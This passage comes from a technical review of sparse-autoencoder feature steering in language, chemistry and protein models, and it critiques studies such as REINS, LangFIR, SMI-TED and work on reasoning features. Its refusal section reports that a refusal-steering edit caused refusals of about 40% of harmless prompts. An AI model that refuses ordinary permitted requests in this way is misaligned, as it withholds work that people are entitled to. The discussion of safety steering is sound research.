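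The lower test scores are a separate side effect. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a test question. It answered more of them wrongly, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. To test whether refusal caused the drop, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which lowered scores by a similar or greater amount. It also led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying one feature this strongly rather than from a special link between refusal and mathematics.

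Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, used a group of features instead. They trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3.5-4B-Base and tested the model on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as research for a film. The unsteered model first begins its answer. The method then estimates which features support that beginning and sets the top 12 to zero. For the first eight tokens only, it also adds two fixed features that are more active in refusals than in other answers. An optional gate applies the edit only if the prompt's features resemble those of harmful prompts.

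| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Harmful answers | Explicit refusals | Unusable text | MMLU-Pro | Test answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 0 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| REINS with the gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

The figures are again percentages. Without the gate, REINS lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by less than 5 points, but it changed more than a quarter of the answers on that test and a second one. Accuracy alone therefore greatly understates the edit's side effects. The gate removes nearly all of them by leaving harmless prompts unsteered. It would protect a single-feature edit in the same way, so the last row is not evidence in favour of groups.

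Ding and colleagues write that editing one feature is too small a change for a refusal signal that is spread across layers. They give this as their reason for choosing the multi-layer version of a rival method, not as an experimental result. Their table also includes a baseline named after the work of O'Brien and colleagues. This baseline left 65% of answers harmful and produced almost no refusals, but it suppresses 40 features, whereas the original study amplified one. The original study also used Phi-3 Mini, which already had extensive safety training. The Qwen base model that Ding and colleagues used rarely refused anything, so there may have been less for a single refusal feature to amplify.

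REINS does support combining features with different functions. Suppressing the harmful features alone produced many harmless answers that were not refusals. Adding the refusal features alone increased refusals but left many harmful answers. Only the combination did well on both harmlessness and refusal.

### Output language

Using more features does not guarantee a better edit. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, and covers 32 languages and 70 questions. Its score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers in the right language and a percentage score for their relevance. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, difference-in-means scored 84.5, prompting scored about 67, and a version of difference-in-means that works on SAE features scored 42.3.

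The SAE version computes the average activation of every feature on the target language, subtracts the average on the source language, and adds the result. It therefore edits every feature whose average differs, and the comparison does not test one feature against many. In fact the two methods are closely related. Averaging h = b + Dz + e over each set of texts and subtracting gives

Δh = DΔz + Δe

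where Δ stands for the difference between the two averages. Ordinary difference-in-means steers along Δh and the SAE version along DΔz. At the same layer, they differ in direction only by Δe, the part of the language difference that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error, or gaps in the languages the SAEs were trained on, may explain the lower score. The results for individual languages fit this. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese, where ordinary difference-in-means scored 97.6, but only 10.0 for Japanese, where difference-in-means scored 84.6.

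The search was also uneven, because difference-in-means could use any of the model's layers, while SAEs existed for only five. The SAE version did best at layer 25 with a strength of 15. These were the last layer with an SAE and the highest strength tried, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (*LangFIR*, 2026) repeated the comparison using SAEs at every layer and giving both methods the same choice of layers and strengths. They steered base models that had to translate an English sentence without being told the target language. Their score multiplies the percentage of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The last column shows results for their own method, which uses a few selected features.

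| Model | Difference-in-means | Same method on SAE features | LangFIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 4.7 | 23.4 |

The large gap found in *CLaS-Bench* almost disappears on the two Gemma models. It remains on Llama, although on two of the three datasets the search for the SAE version again stopped at the last layer and the highest strength allowed.

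LangFIR finds features that are active on nearly every sentence in the target language, then discards those also active on random token sequences. The discarded features mostly respond to patterns such as punctuation and spacing. In Llama, usually fewer than five features per language remain. Without the random-token filter, the score fell by a factor of 19.

Steering with one feature was often enough. In Llama, the top feature alone worked well, and adding the others helped only modestly. Wong and colleagues used a small validation set to choose between one feature, two, and all that passed the filter. Across the nine combinations of three models and three datasets, they chose one feature three times, two features twice and all of them four times. Ablating a language's top two features made Llama worse at predicting text in that language but barely affected other languages, which is good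 evidence that these features are language-specific. The exception was English, which had few features of its own, and ablating them had almost no effect.

Despite these averages, steering failed almost completely for some languages. When a single feature was selected on the validation set for Llama on Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences, the model wrote in the right language at least 44% of the time for six languages and at most 2% of the time for the other six. On WikiMatrix, which comes from Wikipedia, a single feature produced Vietnamese in 2% of cases and Dutch in 1%. On a third dataset, with the same layer, strength and filter threshold but all the surviving features, the figures were 34% and 24%. The texts differ, so the extra features may not be the whole reason for the higher figures, but a single feature clearly did not work for every language.

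Language may be unusually well suited to single features. Nearly every token in a text belongs to a language, and a text seldom mixes languages, so an SAE has plenty of examples from which to learn a separate feature for each language.

### Sentiment and the cost of extra features

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four ways of ranking features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. They used between 100 and 1,500 of the top-ranked features to change the sentiment of a text, make it less toxic, or make the model choose between its own knowledge and the prompt. Success generally rose at first as they used more features, then levelled off or fell as they added ones with little or harmful effect.

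Next they kept the top 50 features and replaced the following 50 with 50 chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random groups they tried beat the original top 100. They take this as direct evidence that better groups exist. It probably is, but the best of 32 noisy results would look good even if all the groups were equally effective.

Their explanation is that an SAE can split a concept among similar features, some of which may rank low because they are seldom active on the example texts, even though steering them would work. Their method, NIFS, therefore takes the high-ranking features and adds those with the most similar decoder directions. The more an added feature differs from the nearest high-ranking one, the less weight it gets.

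On sentiment, NIFS improved all four rankings in both models, by 0.6 to 3 percentage points. The choice of ranking made more difference, with success rates on Llama ranging from 47% to 67% under NIFS. Difference-in-means reached 45%, and the rate without steering was 38%. A group of SAE features therefore beat difference-in-means here, the opposite of the result in *CLaS-Bench*. The smallest group had 100 features, so the experiment can't show whether one, five or ten would have done as well.

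### What a fair comparison must match

None of these studies clearly shows whether steering many features works better than steering one, because the number of features is rarely the only thing that changes.

O'Brien and colleagues found their feature with one refusal and 250 screening prompts. REINS used about 600 disguised harmful prompts for calibration, plus harmless counterparts. A group of features chosen with more labelled examples may outperform a single feature because of the extra examples. Both edits should therefore use the same data and be tested on prompts that neither has seen.

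A pool of 100 features offers 100 single-feature edits but 4,950 pairs, and more if the weights within each pair vary. The best of 4,950 noisy scores will tend to exceed the best of 100 even if pairs have no real advantage. The search over single features and the search over pairs should therefore have the same number of trials and the same layers and strengths to choose from. If either search finds its best setting at the edge of the range tried, it should continue past that edge.

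If k decoder directions are at right angles and each is added at the same strength, the combined edit is √k times as long as a single one, so ten features move the activation about 3.2 times as far as one. An experiment that sets every feature to a fixed strength would not separate the benefit of using more features from the effect of a larger edit.

**On-target effect.** Edits of equal length can change the target property by different amounts, so a comparison of side effects should also hold this on-target effect constant. Results from O'Brien and colleagues allow such a comparison. They tested a method that makes 64 attention heads focus on a safety instruction, and it led Phi-3 Mini to refuse 91.6% of harmful prompts. Clamping the refusal feature at 10 produced a similar rate, 90.7%. At that level, the feature caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts than the attention method (40.6%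 against 56.4%) and left a slightly higher MMLU score (58.6% against 56.3%). Using the feature clamped at 12 instead would have reversed both results.

Edits of the same length will seldom have the same on-target effect. The practical solution is to run each edit at many strengths, plot side effects against on-target effect, and report its length at each point.

### If many features win

If a group of features still did better than the best single feature after all this matching, the last of the claim's four statements would be false for that property, but the other three could still hold. In the constructed example, the "French news" feature could fairly be called "meaningful but incomplete", because it is real and useful but covers only some French text and brings a style with it.

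The larger the group of features, the less credit the dictionary deserves for the group's success. If there are as many independent directions as the activation has coordinates, they can produce any edit, even if they are random. The general-text SAEs in GPT-2 Small came close to this problem, since they needed dozens of features to do what random directions did equally well. A group of features should therefore have to outperform an equally large group of random directions, with the same freedom to set the weights.

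Editing a large group of features also loses much of the interpretability that makes SAE features attractive. A developer can read the labels of the 14 features that REINS edits for a given prompt and check whether they make sense. Nobody is likely to do that for several hundred features with different weights, so such an edit is not much easier to interpret than a difference-in-means direction.

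## Molecules and proteins: edits to properties that can be measured

Most steering experiments on text depend on a judge, and people agree only moderately about whether a steered answer expresses a concept. Some language models read and write molecules instead of sentences, and experiments on them largely avoid this problem because ordinary software can check whether an edited molecule contains a nitrate group, how much it weighs and how many rings it has. The same software can calculate hundreds of properties unrelated to the feature's label, so side effects are as easy to measure as the intended effect.

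Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) ran the main test of single features in this domain, in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*. They removed chemical groups by ablating one feature at a time, and some of the results look very precise, but they never used the software to measure what else had changed.

### Molecules as text

SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) represents a molecule as a string of characters. A program starts at one atom and follows the bonds, writing a letter for each atom and usually leaving out hydrogen. Ethanol is written CCO. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, and benzene is c1ccccc1, where the lower-case letters mark an aromatic ring. A language model can learn to predict these characters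 as it learns to predict words.

Many strings do not describe a possible molecule. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) list several ways to make a string invalid in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* Deleting the first digit from benzene's string leaves a ring that never closes. Changing CC(=O)CO to C=C(=O)CO gives one carbon atom five bonds, when it can have only four. Software catches both errors, so the share of invalid strings is a simple measure of the damage an edit does. A program can also count the nitrates or carbonyls in any valid molecule using SMARTS, a related notation for search patterns.

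The same molecule can be written as many different SMILES strings, because the program that writes the string can start at any atom. Kenneth and colleagues trained SAEs on MolFormer, a chemistry model whose training data contained only one standard string per molecule. They found features, mostly in early layers, that track position in the string rather than chemistry. Rewriting a molecule in a different order disturbed the model's activations more than making the string invalid did. A feature that seems to detect a chemical group may therefore partly detect where that group usually appears in the string, so an experimenter should check that an edit still works when the same molecule is written differently.

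The other problem is that some properties cannot change independently. Replacing the oxygen of a ketone with two hydrogens lowers the molecular weight by about 14, however precise the edit, so it would be unfair to count that drop as a side effect of the feature. A better baseline is the smallest chemical change that removes the targeted group.

### Removing one group from a molecule

Cohen and colleagues studied SMI-TED, a model with 289 million parameters. Its encoder compresses a whole molecule into one list of 768 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the molecule's SMILES string from that list. They trained an SAE on the lists for five million molecules, with 6,144 features, of which at most 80 are active at once. Because each molecule has a single list, there are no token positions to choose between, and an edit acts on the whole molecule.

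Each edit set a single feature to zero (zero-ablation). The result was then decoded, and the new molecule was compared with the old one. Ablating a feature for the carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) replaced the carbonyl with a pentyl chain and preserved the core of the molecule. Ablating an amine feature replaced the amine with a methyl group. Ablating a fluoride feature replaced the fluorine with a methyl group, a hydroxyl group or another halide, depending on the molecule.

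In each of these examples the labelled group disappeared, as expected from its label, but its replacement could change other properties. The carbonyl edit put in a five-carbon pentyl chain, which probably made the molecule greasier as well as larger. A hydroxyl group attracts water and a methyl group does not, so steering the fluoride feature could raise or lower solubility. The examples are also selected, so they don't give a success rate. Cohen and colleagues show a few molecules for each of three features, and their appendix adds four more features, each tested on the three molecules that activate it most.

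They also tested features as detectors of 14 chemical groups, using the ordinary F1 score. The best feature scored higher than the best neuron for every group, and the table shows five of the groups. The last column estimates the score of a detector that marks every molecule as containing the group, assuming the test molecules have the same mix of groups as the training set.

| Group | Share of molecules | Best feature | Best neuron | Always "yes" |
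|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.8% | 0.933 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The SAE's advantage is greatest for rare groups. The perfect score for nitrate should be read with caution, because Cohen and colleagues report the best result from five validation folds and do not say how many nitrates each fold contained. A sample of 10,000 molecules, the size they used elsewhere, would contain about ten nitrates, or two per fold, so a feature could score 1.000 by finding both with no false positives. Still, the best neuron scored so poorly that the SAE's dictionary probably contains a nitrate direction that no neuron tracks.

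The best feature for detecting carbonyl groups is barely better than the best neuron, and not much better than a detector that always answers "yes". Yet even without a good detector, carbonyl is the leading example of successful ablation and the most striking edit. AxBench found the opposite mismatch, with good detectors often steering badly.

### What 749 steerable features amount to

The systematic part of the study used 10,000 drug-like molecules, which activated 2,501 features. For each feature, Cohen and colleagues took up to 100 molecules that activated it, ablated the feature and classified each result as the original molecule, an invalid string, or a valid but different molecule. They report that 749 features, or 30%, "successfully steer molecules to new, valid chemical structures".

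This count is weak evidence of specificity, because any valid new molecule qualifies. The fluoride feature would count as steerable even if ablating it removed a ring and left the fluorine in place. Cohen and colleagues also do not state how many of a feature's molecules had to change for the feature to count.

Cohen and colleagues checked consistency using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. They found that the most stable and steerable features had similar distances from molecule to molecule, and concluded that such a feature most likely changes most molecules in the same way. But two quite different edits can have the same distance. The table shows a constructed example in which three edits remove the fluorine from fluorobenzene, Fc1ccccc1, with the kinds of replacements that Cohen and colleagues saw for their fluoride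 feature.

| Result | String | Distance | Fluorine atoms | Molecular weight | Polar surface area (Å²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | Cc1ccccc1 | 1 | −1 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Phenol | Oc1ccccc1 | 1 | −1 | −2.0 | +20.2 |
| Chlorobenzene | Clc1ccccc1 | 2 | −1 | +16.5 | 0 |

All three edits have the same on-target effect. Toluene and phenol are also equally far from the original string, but only phenol gains a polar group, which would affect how the molecule behaves in water.

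The comparison with neurons has a different weakness. Replacing a neuron's value with its average never produced a valid new molecule, and it produced an invalid string for only 14 of the 768 neurons. Cohen and colleagues conclude that neurons do not allow targeted changes. But they set features to zero and neurons to their mean, and they tested each feature on molecules that activated it but each neuron on the molecules that gave it its highest and lowest values. They also did not match the lengths of the edits. Ablating a feature moves the activation along a direction that can involve all 768 coordinates, while resetting a neuron changes only one. An edit of the same length as the feature edit, but in a random direction, would have been a better control.

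Reconstruction error may also have affected the feature edits but not the neuron resets, since only the feature edits go through an SAE. The description of the method does not mention adding the error back. If it was not added back, decoding the unedited reconstructions would show how many molecules changed because of the error alone.

### The missing table

Cohen and colleagues calculated 1,613 descriptors, which are numerical properties such as weight and surface area, for every molecule in their datasets. To test steering, they took the three features that correlated best with a descriptor, ablated each in the three molecules where it was most active, and recalculated only that descriptor. They had nearly everything they needed to test properly for side effects, but they did not check whether the other descriptors changed.

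The natural next step is a table like Anthropic's grid, with computed properties in place of the bias scores. If p_k(m) is property k of molecule m, and m' is the molecule after ablating feature j, the entry is the average change over all the molecules that activate the feature:

Δ(j, k) = average of p_k(m') − p_k(m)

Dividing each column by that property's normal spread would make the columns comparable. For a fluoride feature, the table should show a large drop in fluorine atoms and little change in the numbers of rings, amines and carbonyls. Edits can cancel out in an average, as when one molecule gains a polar group and another loses one, so the table also needs the average absolute change. Invalid results need their own column because their properties can't be calculated. Leaving them out would make a feature look too precise if it made most molecules invalid and changed only the intended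 property in the rest.

The same table could compare one feature with several. Cohen and colleagues found that each descriptor correlated at 0.3 or more with an average of 6.4 features, so a single feature may carry only part of a property. They report no multi-feature baseline. Kenneth and colleagues describe an example in MolFormer, which seems to have no dedicated feature for either amides or carboxylic acids. An amide activates features for C=O and C–N, and a carboxylic acid activates those for C=O and C–O. If SMI-TED works similarly, ablating a shared feature would affect both groups.

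In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a small model that writes molecules one token at a time. They recorded the SAE features of a reference molecule, then added a scaled copy of all of these features at once while the model generated new molecules. The new molecules usually became more similar to one another, and for some references they also became more similar to the reference. With complex references or strong steering, the share of valid molecules could fall drastically. Varadi and colleagues call these results preliminary. They did not test the features one at a time, so the experiment shows only that a group of features can move the output towards a general region of chemical space.

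### Toxicity and opioid receptors

Some of the labels in SMI-TED go beyond anything software can read off a molecule. Cohen and colleagues trained one classifier to predict toxicity to mitochondria from all 768 neurons and another to predict it from all 6,144 features. The two did equally well, but 213 neurons had statistically significant coefficients, against only 19 features. (The paper gives these as 0.277% and 0.003%. The correct figures are 27.7% and 0.31%.)

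They take this to mean that the SAE concentrates the toxicity signal in a few features, but the evidence is weak. They did not test a classifier that used only the 19 features. The dataset has 3,742 molecules, fewer than the number of features, and ordinary significance tests are unreliable when a model has more coefficients than examples. Even if all 6,144 features were useless, valid tests at their threshold of 0.05 would flag about 307 by chance, so a count of 19 suggests that the test was not working as intended.

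Cohen and colleagues also describe a feature that responds to drugs acting on opioid receptors. It was strongly active on three compounds with known receptor data, all of which bind to the same three kinds of opioid receptor. Two of these compounds have closely related structures, so the three amount to about two independent examples. The researchers searched for the feature whose strongly activating molecules had the most biological targets in common. This favoured features with few compounds, because each additional molecule can shorten the list of shared targets but never lengthen it.

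The feature, number 2201, is also one of the top three in the toxicity classifier. It may respond to a structure that matters for both opioid activity and toxicity, or one of the labels may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues do not report steering this feature towards opioid activity. The result would be hard to score, because checking whether the new molecule binds to the receptor would take a laboratory experiment or another model.

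### Single features in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats it as text written in a 20-letter alphabet. Some properties, such as net charge, can be calculated directly from the sequence. Others depend on how the chain folds, which another model has to predict.

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) clamped single SAE features in the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They chose four structures and the feature that best detected each one. Starting from short random sequences, they clamped the feature, had the model rewrite every position, and used separate software to look for the structure. The clamp values are relative to the highest activation on real proteins, and each figure comes from 100 sequences.

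| Clamp | Residues in helices | Residues in strands | Coiled coils detected | Complete zinc fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0.1% | 0% | None |
| 1 | 73% | 2.9% | 0% | None |
| 3 | 76% | 3.3% | 4% | None |
| 5 | 72% | 11.0% | 6% | None |

Only the helix feature looks like a clear success, and even that result is doubtful because the clamped and baseline sequences were selected differently. Hinjos and Urcelay had the model make 100 attempts at each clamped sequence and kept the one with the highest feature activation, but for the unclamped baseline they kept the last attempt. The rise from 54% to 73% therefore combines the effects of clamping and selection, and stronger clamping added almost nothing. Applying the same selection to 100 unclamped attempts would separate the two effects.

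The zinc finger feature was the best detector of the four, with an F1 score of 0.907, but clamping it never produced a complete zinc finger. According to Hinjos and Urcelay, a clamp changes which amino acids are likely at each position, which is enough for a helix but not for a zinc finger. A helix depends mostly on neighbouring amino acids, while a zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines arranged so that together they hold a zinc ion. Clamping the coiled-coil feature seemed to work, but inspection showed that the apparent coiled coils were long single helices that the detection software had miscounted. The score was wrong even though no language model had judged it.

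In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) had more success editing many features at once. The model they edited, RFdiffusion, generates a protein's three-dimensional backbone by gradually removing noise, and is not a language model. They scaled up the features associated with helices and scaled down those associated with strands, and the share of helices rose steadily with the strength of the edit. The share of strands fell, but they had effectively built this in by selecting features that distinguish the two. At high strengths the backbones broke down. A review by Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz (2025), *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design*, mentions that SAE features have also been used to make predicted structures more hydrophobic and to make an enzyme generator produce more active amylases.

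### When the same predictor guides and scores the edit

The largest reported gains in proteins come from activation steering without an SAE. In *Steering Protein Language Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-means directions to make proteins related to the enzyme lysozyme more soluble or more resistant to heat. In a larger version of ESM-2, steering raised the average predicted melting temperature from 56 to 82 °C, while fine-tuning raised it to 64 °C. Predicted solubility rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

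These are predictions, and the same predictors helped create the steering directions. To build the direction for heat resistance, Huang and colleagues ran their predictor on known sequences, then took examples of stable proteins from those it placed above 70 °C and unstable ones from those below 50 °C. They used the same predictor to score the steered proteins.

The trouble is easiest to see by splitting the prediction g into the true property p and an error ε:

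g(x) = p(x) + ε(x)

Proteins with high predicted stability tend to be more stable, but the predictor also tends to overestimate their stability, because an overestimate helps a protein get into the high-scoring group. The average difference between the groups therefore points partly towards greater stability and partly towards features that cause overestimates. Steering along this difference raises predicted stability by the change in actual stability plus the change in the predictor's error, and the two can't be separated using the score alone. A second predictor with different errors would include less of the first predictor's error, and a laboratory measurement would include none of it. Here the steering and scoring methods overlap further, because both predictors take their input from ESM-2, one of the models that Huang and colleagues steered.

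The solubility predictor's errors are large enough to matter. It was right for 71% of a test set in which half the proteins were soluble. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained the predictors from the published recipe and steered ESM-2 strongly towards solubility. One output was a long repeat of a single amino acid, glycine. The retrained solubility predictor gave it a 0.99 probability of being soluble, but ESMFold, a model that predicts protein structures, gave very low confidence that it would fold.

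Properties that a program can compute exactly, such as the number of carbonyls in a molecule or the total charge of a protein, have no ε, so this kind of circularity cannot arise. An edit can still reach the target in a useless way. For example, a chain made only of lysine would have a very high positive charge. The other columns of the table therefore matter even when the target column is exact.

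### Activations that leave the normal range

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failure inside the model. For natural proteins, they recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the 1,280 coordinates at a middle layer. They then measured how far a sequence's activations lie from the mean:

M = average over positions of Σ ((h_d − μ_d) / σ_d)²

The average M fell from 1,226 in unsteered sequences to 642 under strong steering, close to the 604 of random amino acid sequences. The steered activations had therefore moved too close to the average, losing the variation that distinguishes one natural protein from another. Huang and colleagues' method rescales each edited activation to its original length, but this did not prevent the loss of variation.

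The problem often did not show in the property score. For proteins that started with low solubility, strengthening the edit raised predicted solubility from 0.12 to 0.38, while ESMFold's confidence score fell from 0.66 to 0.33. For proteins chosen without regard to solubility, predicted solubility fell from 0.51 to 0.40 at half the strength that Huang and colleagues recommend. Results from proteins selected because they had room to improve may not hold for ordinary proteins.

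These experiments used difference-in-means at every layer, so they do not show that clamping one SAE feature would cause the same collapse. Hinjos and Urcelay tried to prevent this kind of problem by training a second network to move edited activations back towards realistic values. The correction worked on a single activation, but its advantage disappeared once the model had turned the activations into a finished sequence.

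They also found that steering was not always the cause of damage to proteins. Repeatedly masking and rewriting parts of a sequence without steering cut ESMFold's confidence by 27% to 55%, and adding strong steering made little further difference. Without that control, the loss would have looked like an effect of steering.

Zhang and colleagues instead discarded finished sequences whose M was too low. At half of the recommended strength, this raised the average predicted solubility from 0.40 to 0.49 and ESMFold's confidence from 0.40 to 0.65, but only 16% of the sequences passed the filter. Applying the same filter to unsteered sequences kept half of them, with a solubility of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.72. Among filtered sequences, steering for heat resistance still raised the predicted melting temperature from 52 to 64 °C, but steering for solubility lowered the predicted solubility.

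## Reasoning features that respond to a few words

No program can check a passage for reasoning the way one can count the fluorine atoms in a molecule, so researchers have to use examples to find reasoning features. Those examples tend to share certain words as well as a way of thinking. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features found this way respond to the reasoning or to the words. Most of the features became more active when the researchers inserted a few words into ordinary web text, and none of the others they examined passed a stricter test.

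These tests check the first of the claim's four statements, that the label predicts when a feature is active. They also matter for steering. A model that has just written "wait" may well go on to reconsider its answer, so a feature for the word could look like a feature for reconsidering.

### How the search finds candidates

The search compares a feature's activations on two kinds of text. For reasoning, Ma and colleagues used written-out solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems and, separately, worked answers to about 6,000 questions on general subjects. For comparison they used the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on any token of a passage. The score for a feature is Cohen's d:

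d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

where s is the standard deviation within the two groups. They kept the 100 features with the highest d, after a correction for the number of features searched. The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. So the features do distinguish one kind of text from the other, but that leaves open what they respond to.

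The table shows the problem for backtracking, which means giving up one plan for another. The examples at top right and bottom left come from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the other two are invented.

| | Contains "wait" | Does not contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | "Wait, that road is closed, so we should turn round." | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." |
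| No backtracking | "Please wait by the entrance." | "The museum opens at ten." |

A search that contrasts reasoning with web text mostly compares text that has both the word "wait" and backtracking with text that has neither, so a feature for either one would get a high score. Distinguishing the two features requires text that has one without the other. "Please wait by the entrance" is a hard negative for the label "backtracking" because it resembles backtracking text but contains no backtracking.

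### Why an SAE might learn the word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for words. They write the activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue such as "wait", which is the same every time. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of the k directions, all at right angles to one another.

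If the SAE's activations minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of their sizes, every coordinate shrinks by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 varying directions, the cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The varying part is just as long on average, but each of its coordinates is typically only about 0.1, and nearly all of them fall below the cut-off of 0.25. The SAE keeps 56% of the cue's squared length and about 0.2% of the varying part's.

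In general, the expected squared length that survives from the varying part is at most

b² × 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Ma and colleagues offer this argument to motivate their tests, not to describe how SAEs train. It assumes that the varying part has no pattern. Real reasoning has recurring steps, such as checking an answer or splitting a problem into cases, and an SAE could learn a direction for one of them. The argument therefore explains how a feature could come to respond to a cue instead of to reasoning, but it doesn't show that this must happen.

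### Inserting a few words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into web passages using eight methods, which included putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, replacing existing words with them, and adding two- and three-token phrases. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using d, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

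They repeated the experiment in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones used each of the two collections of reasoning text with three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer in a DeepSeek reasoning model. Six more used older models, and two ranked the features by a different measure. The table adds up the main configurations, so a feature selected with both collections counts twice.

| Effect of the inserted words | d | Features | Share |
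|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 364 | 26% |

The share of features with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90%. The paper's summary gives this range for all 22 configurations, but including the other eight widens it to 43% to 96%. The strength of the effect also depended heavily on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 4% of the candidates showed a large effect.

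Inserting a few words can reliably increase a feature's activation without raising it to the level that reasoning text produces. For one configuration in the larger Gemma 3 model, Ma and colleagues report that inserting the words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features account for most of the change in the mean.

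The study also compares altered passages only with unaltered ones. Putting any three words at the front of a short passage disturbs it, so a control with random words inserted in the same way would show how much of the effect depends on the particular words.

### Searching for counterexamples

The features that didn't respond to inserted words might still have responded to something other than reasoning, such as a longer phrase or a style. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a feature's top tokens and several passages that activated it, and had it guess what the feature responds to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

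- text without reasoning that fits the guess, which counted if it raised the feature above half of its maximum on reasoning text
- rewordings of the feature's strongest passages that keep the reasoning, which counted if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that maximum

Each round produced five texts of each kind. The search stopped once it had three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds.

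One clear example is feature 4010, from layer 22 of the smaller Gemma 3 model, which activates most strongly on passages that work through arithmetic problems. In one, Olivia has 7 marbles and finds 2 more, and in another, three friends share nine cookies. The feature was just as active on a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on to mention crumbs and paper towels. When Gemini reworded the marble problem to start with "Start by noting the 7 marbles", the feature did not activate, although the text still added 7 and 2 to get 9. Someone who had read only the arithmetic passages would probably have labeled the feature "solving a problem step by step".

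Gemini described feature 4010 as a detector for the phrase "First, I need to" that is active on the word "I". But the model processes text from left to right, so the activation on "I" cannot depend on "need to". The trigger must be "First, I" or something earlier. The insertion test had missed this feature, perhaps because it inserted three-token phrases at random points in a passage instead of at the start of a sentence. So a feature that passed this test was not necessarily any closer to representing reasoning.

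Gemini examined 248 of the 364 features left over from the main configurations and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine.

Some of the published counterexamples are less convincing than the one about the table. One passage that activates feature 1123 describes somebody thinking about where AI research has advanced lately. Its rewording only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This removes the deliberation, so a true deliberation feature should be inactive too. For feature 14872, one of the texts supposedly without reasoning describes a person looking for pre-drilled holes to work out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom, which is a small piece of practical reasoning. The rewordings for that feature are better. One divides 17 candies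 between two children without using the word "I", and the feature does not activate.

The search also shows that a label can fail, but it does not measure how often that happens on ordinary text. Counterexamples were easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and three-quarters of these needed no more than two. But they did not run the same procedure on features with uncontroversial labels, such as "baseball". A determined search might find a few failures for those as well, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much worse the reasoning features are.

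### What happened when the features were steered

Ma and colleagues steered only the top three features for mathematics in the larger Gemma 3 model. They added each feature's decoder direction at twice its maximum activation and tested the model on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Feature steered | AIME score | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
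| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

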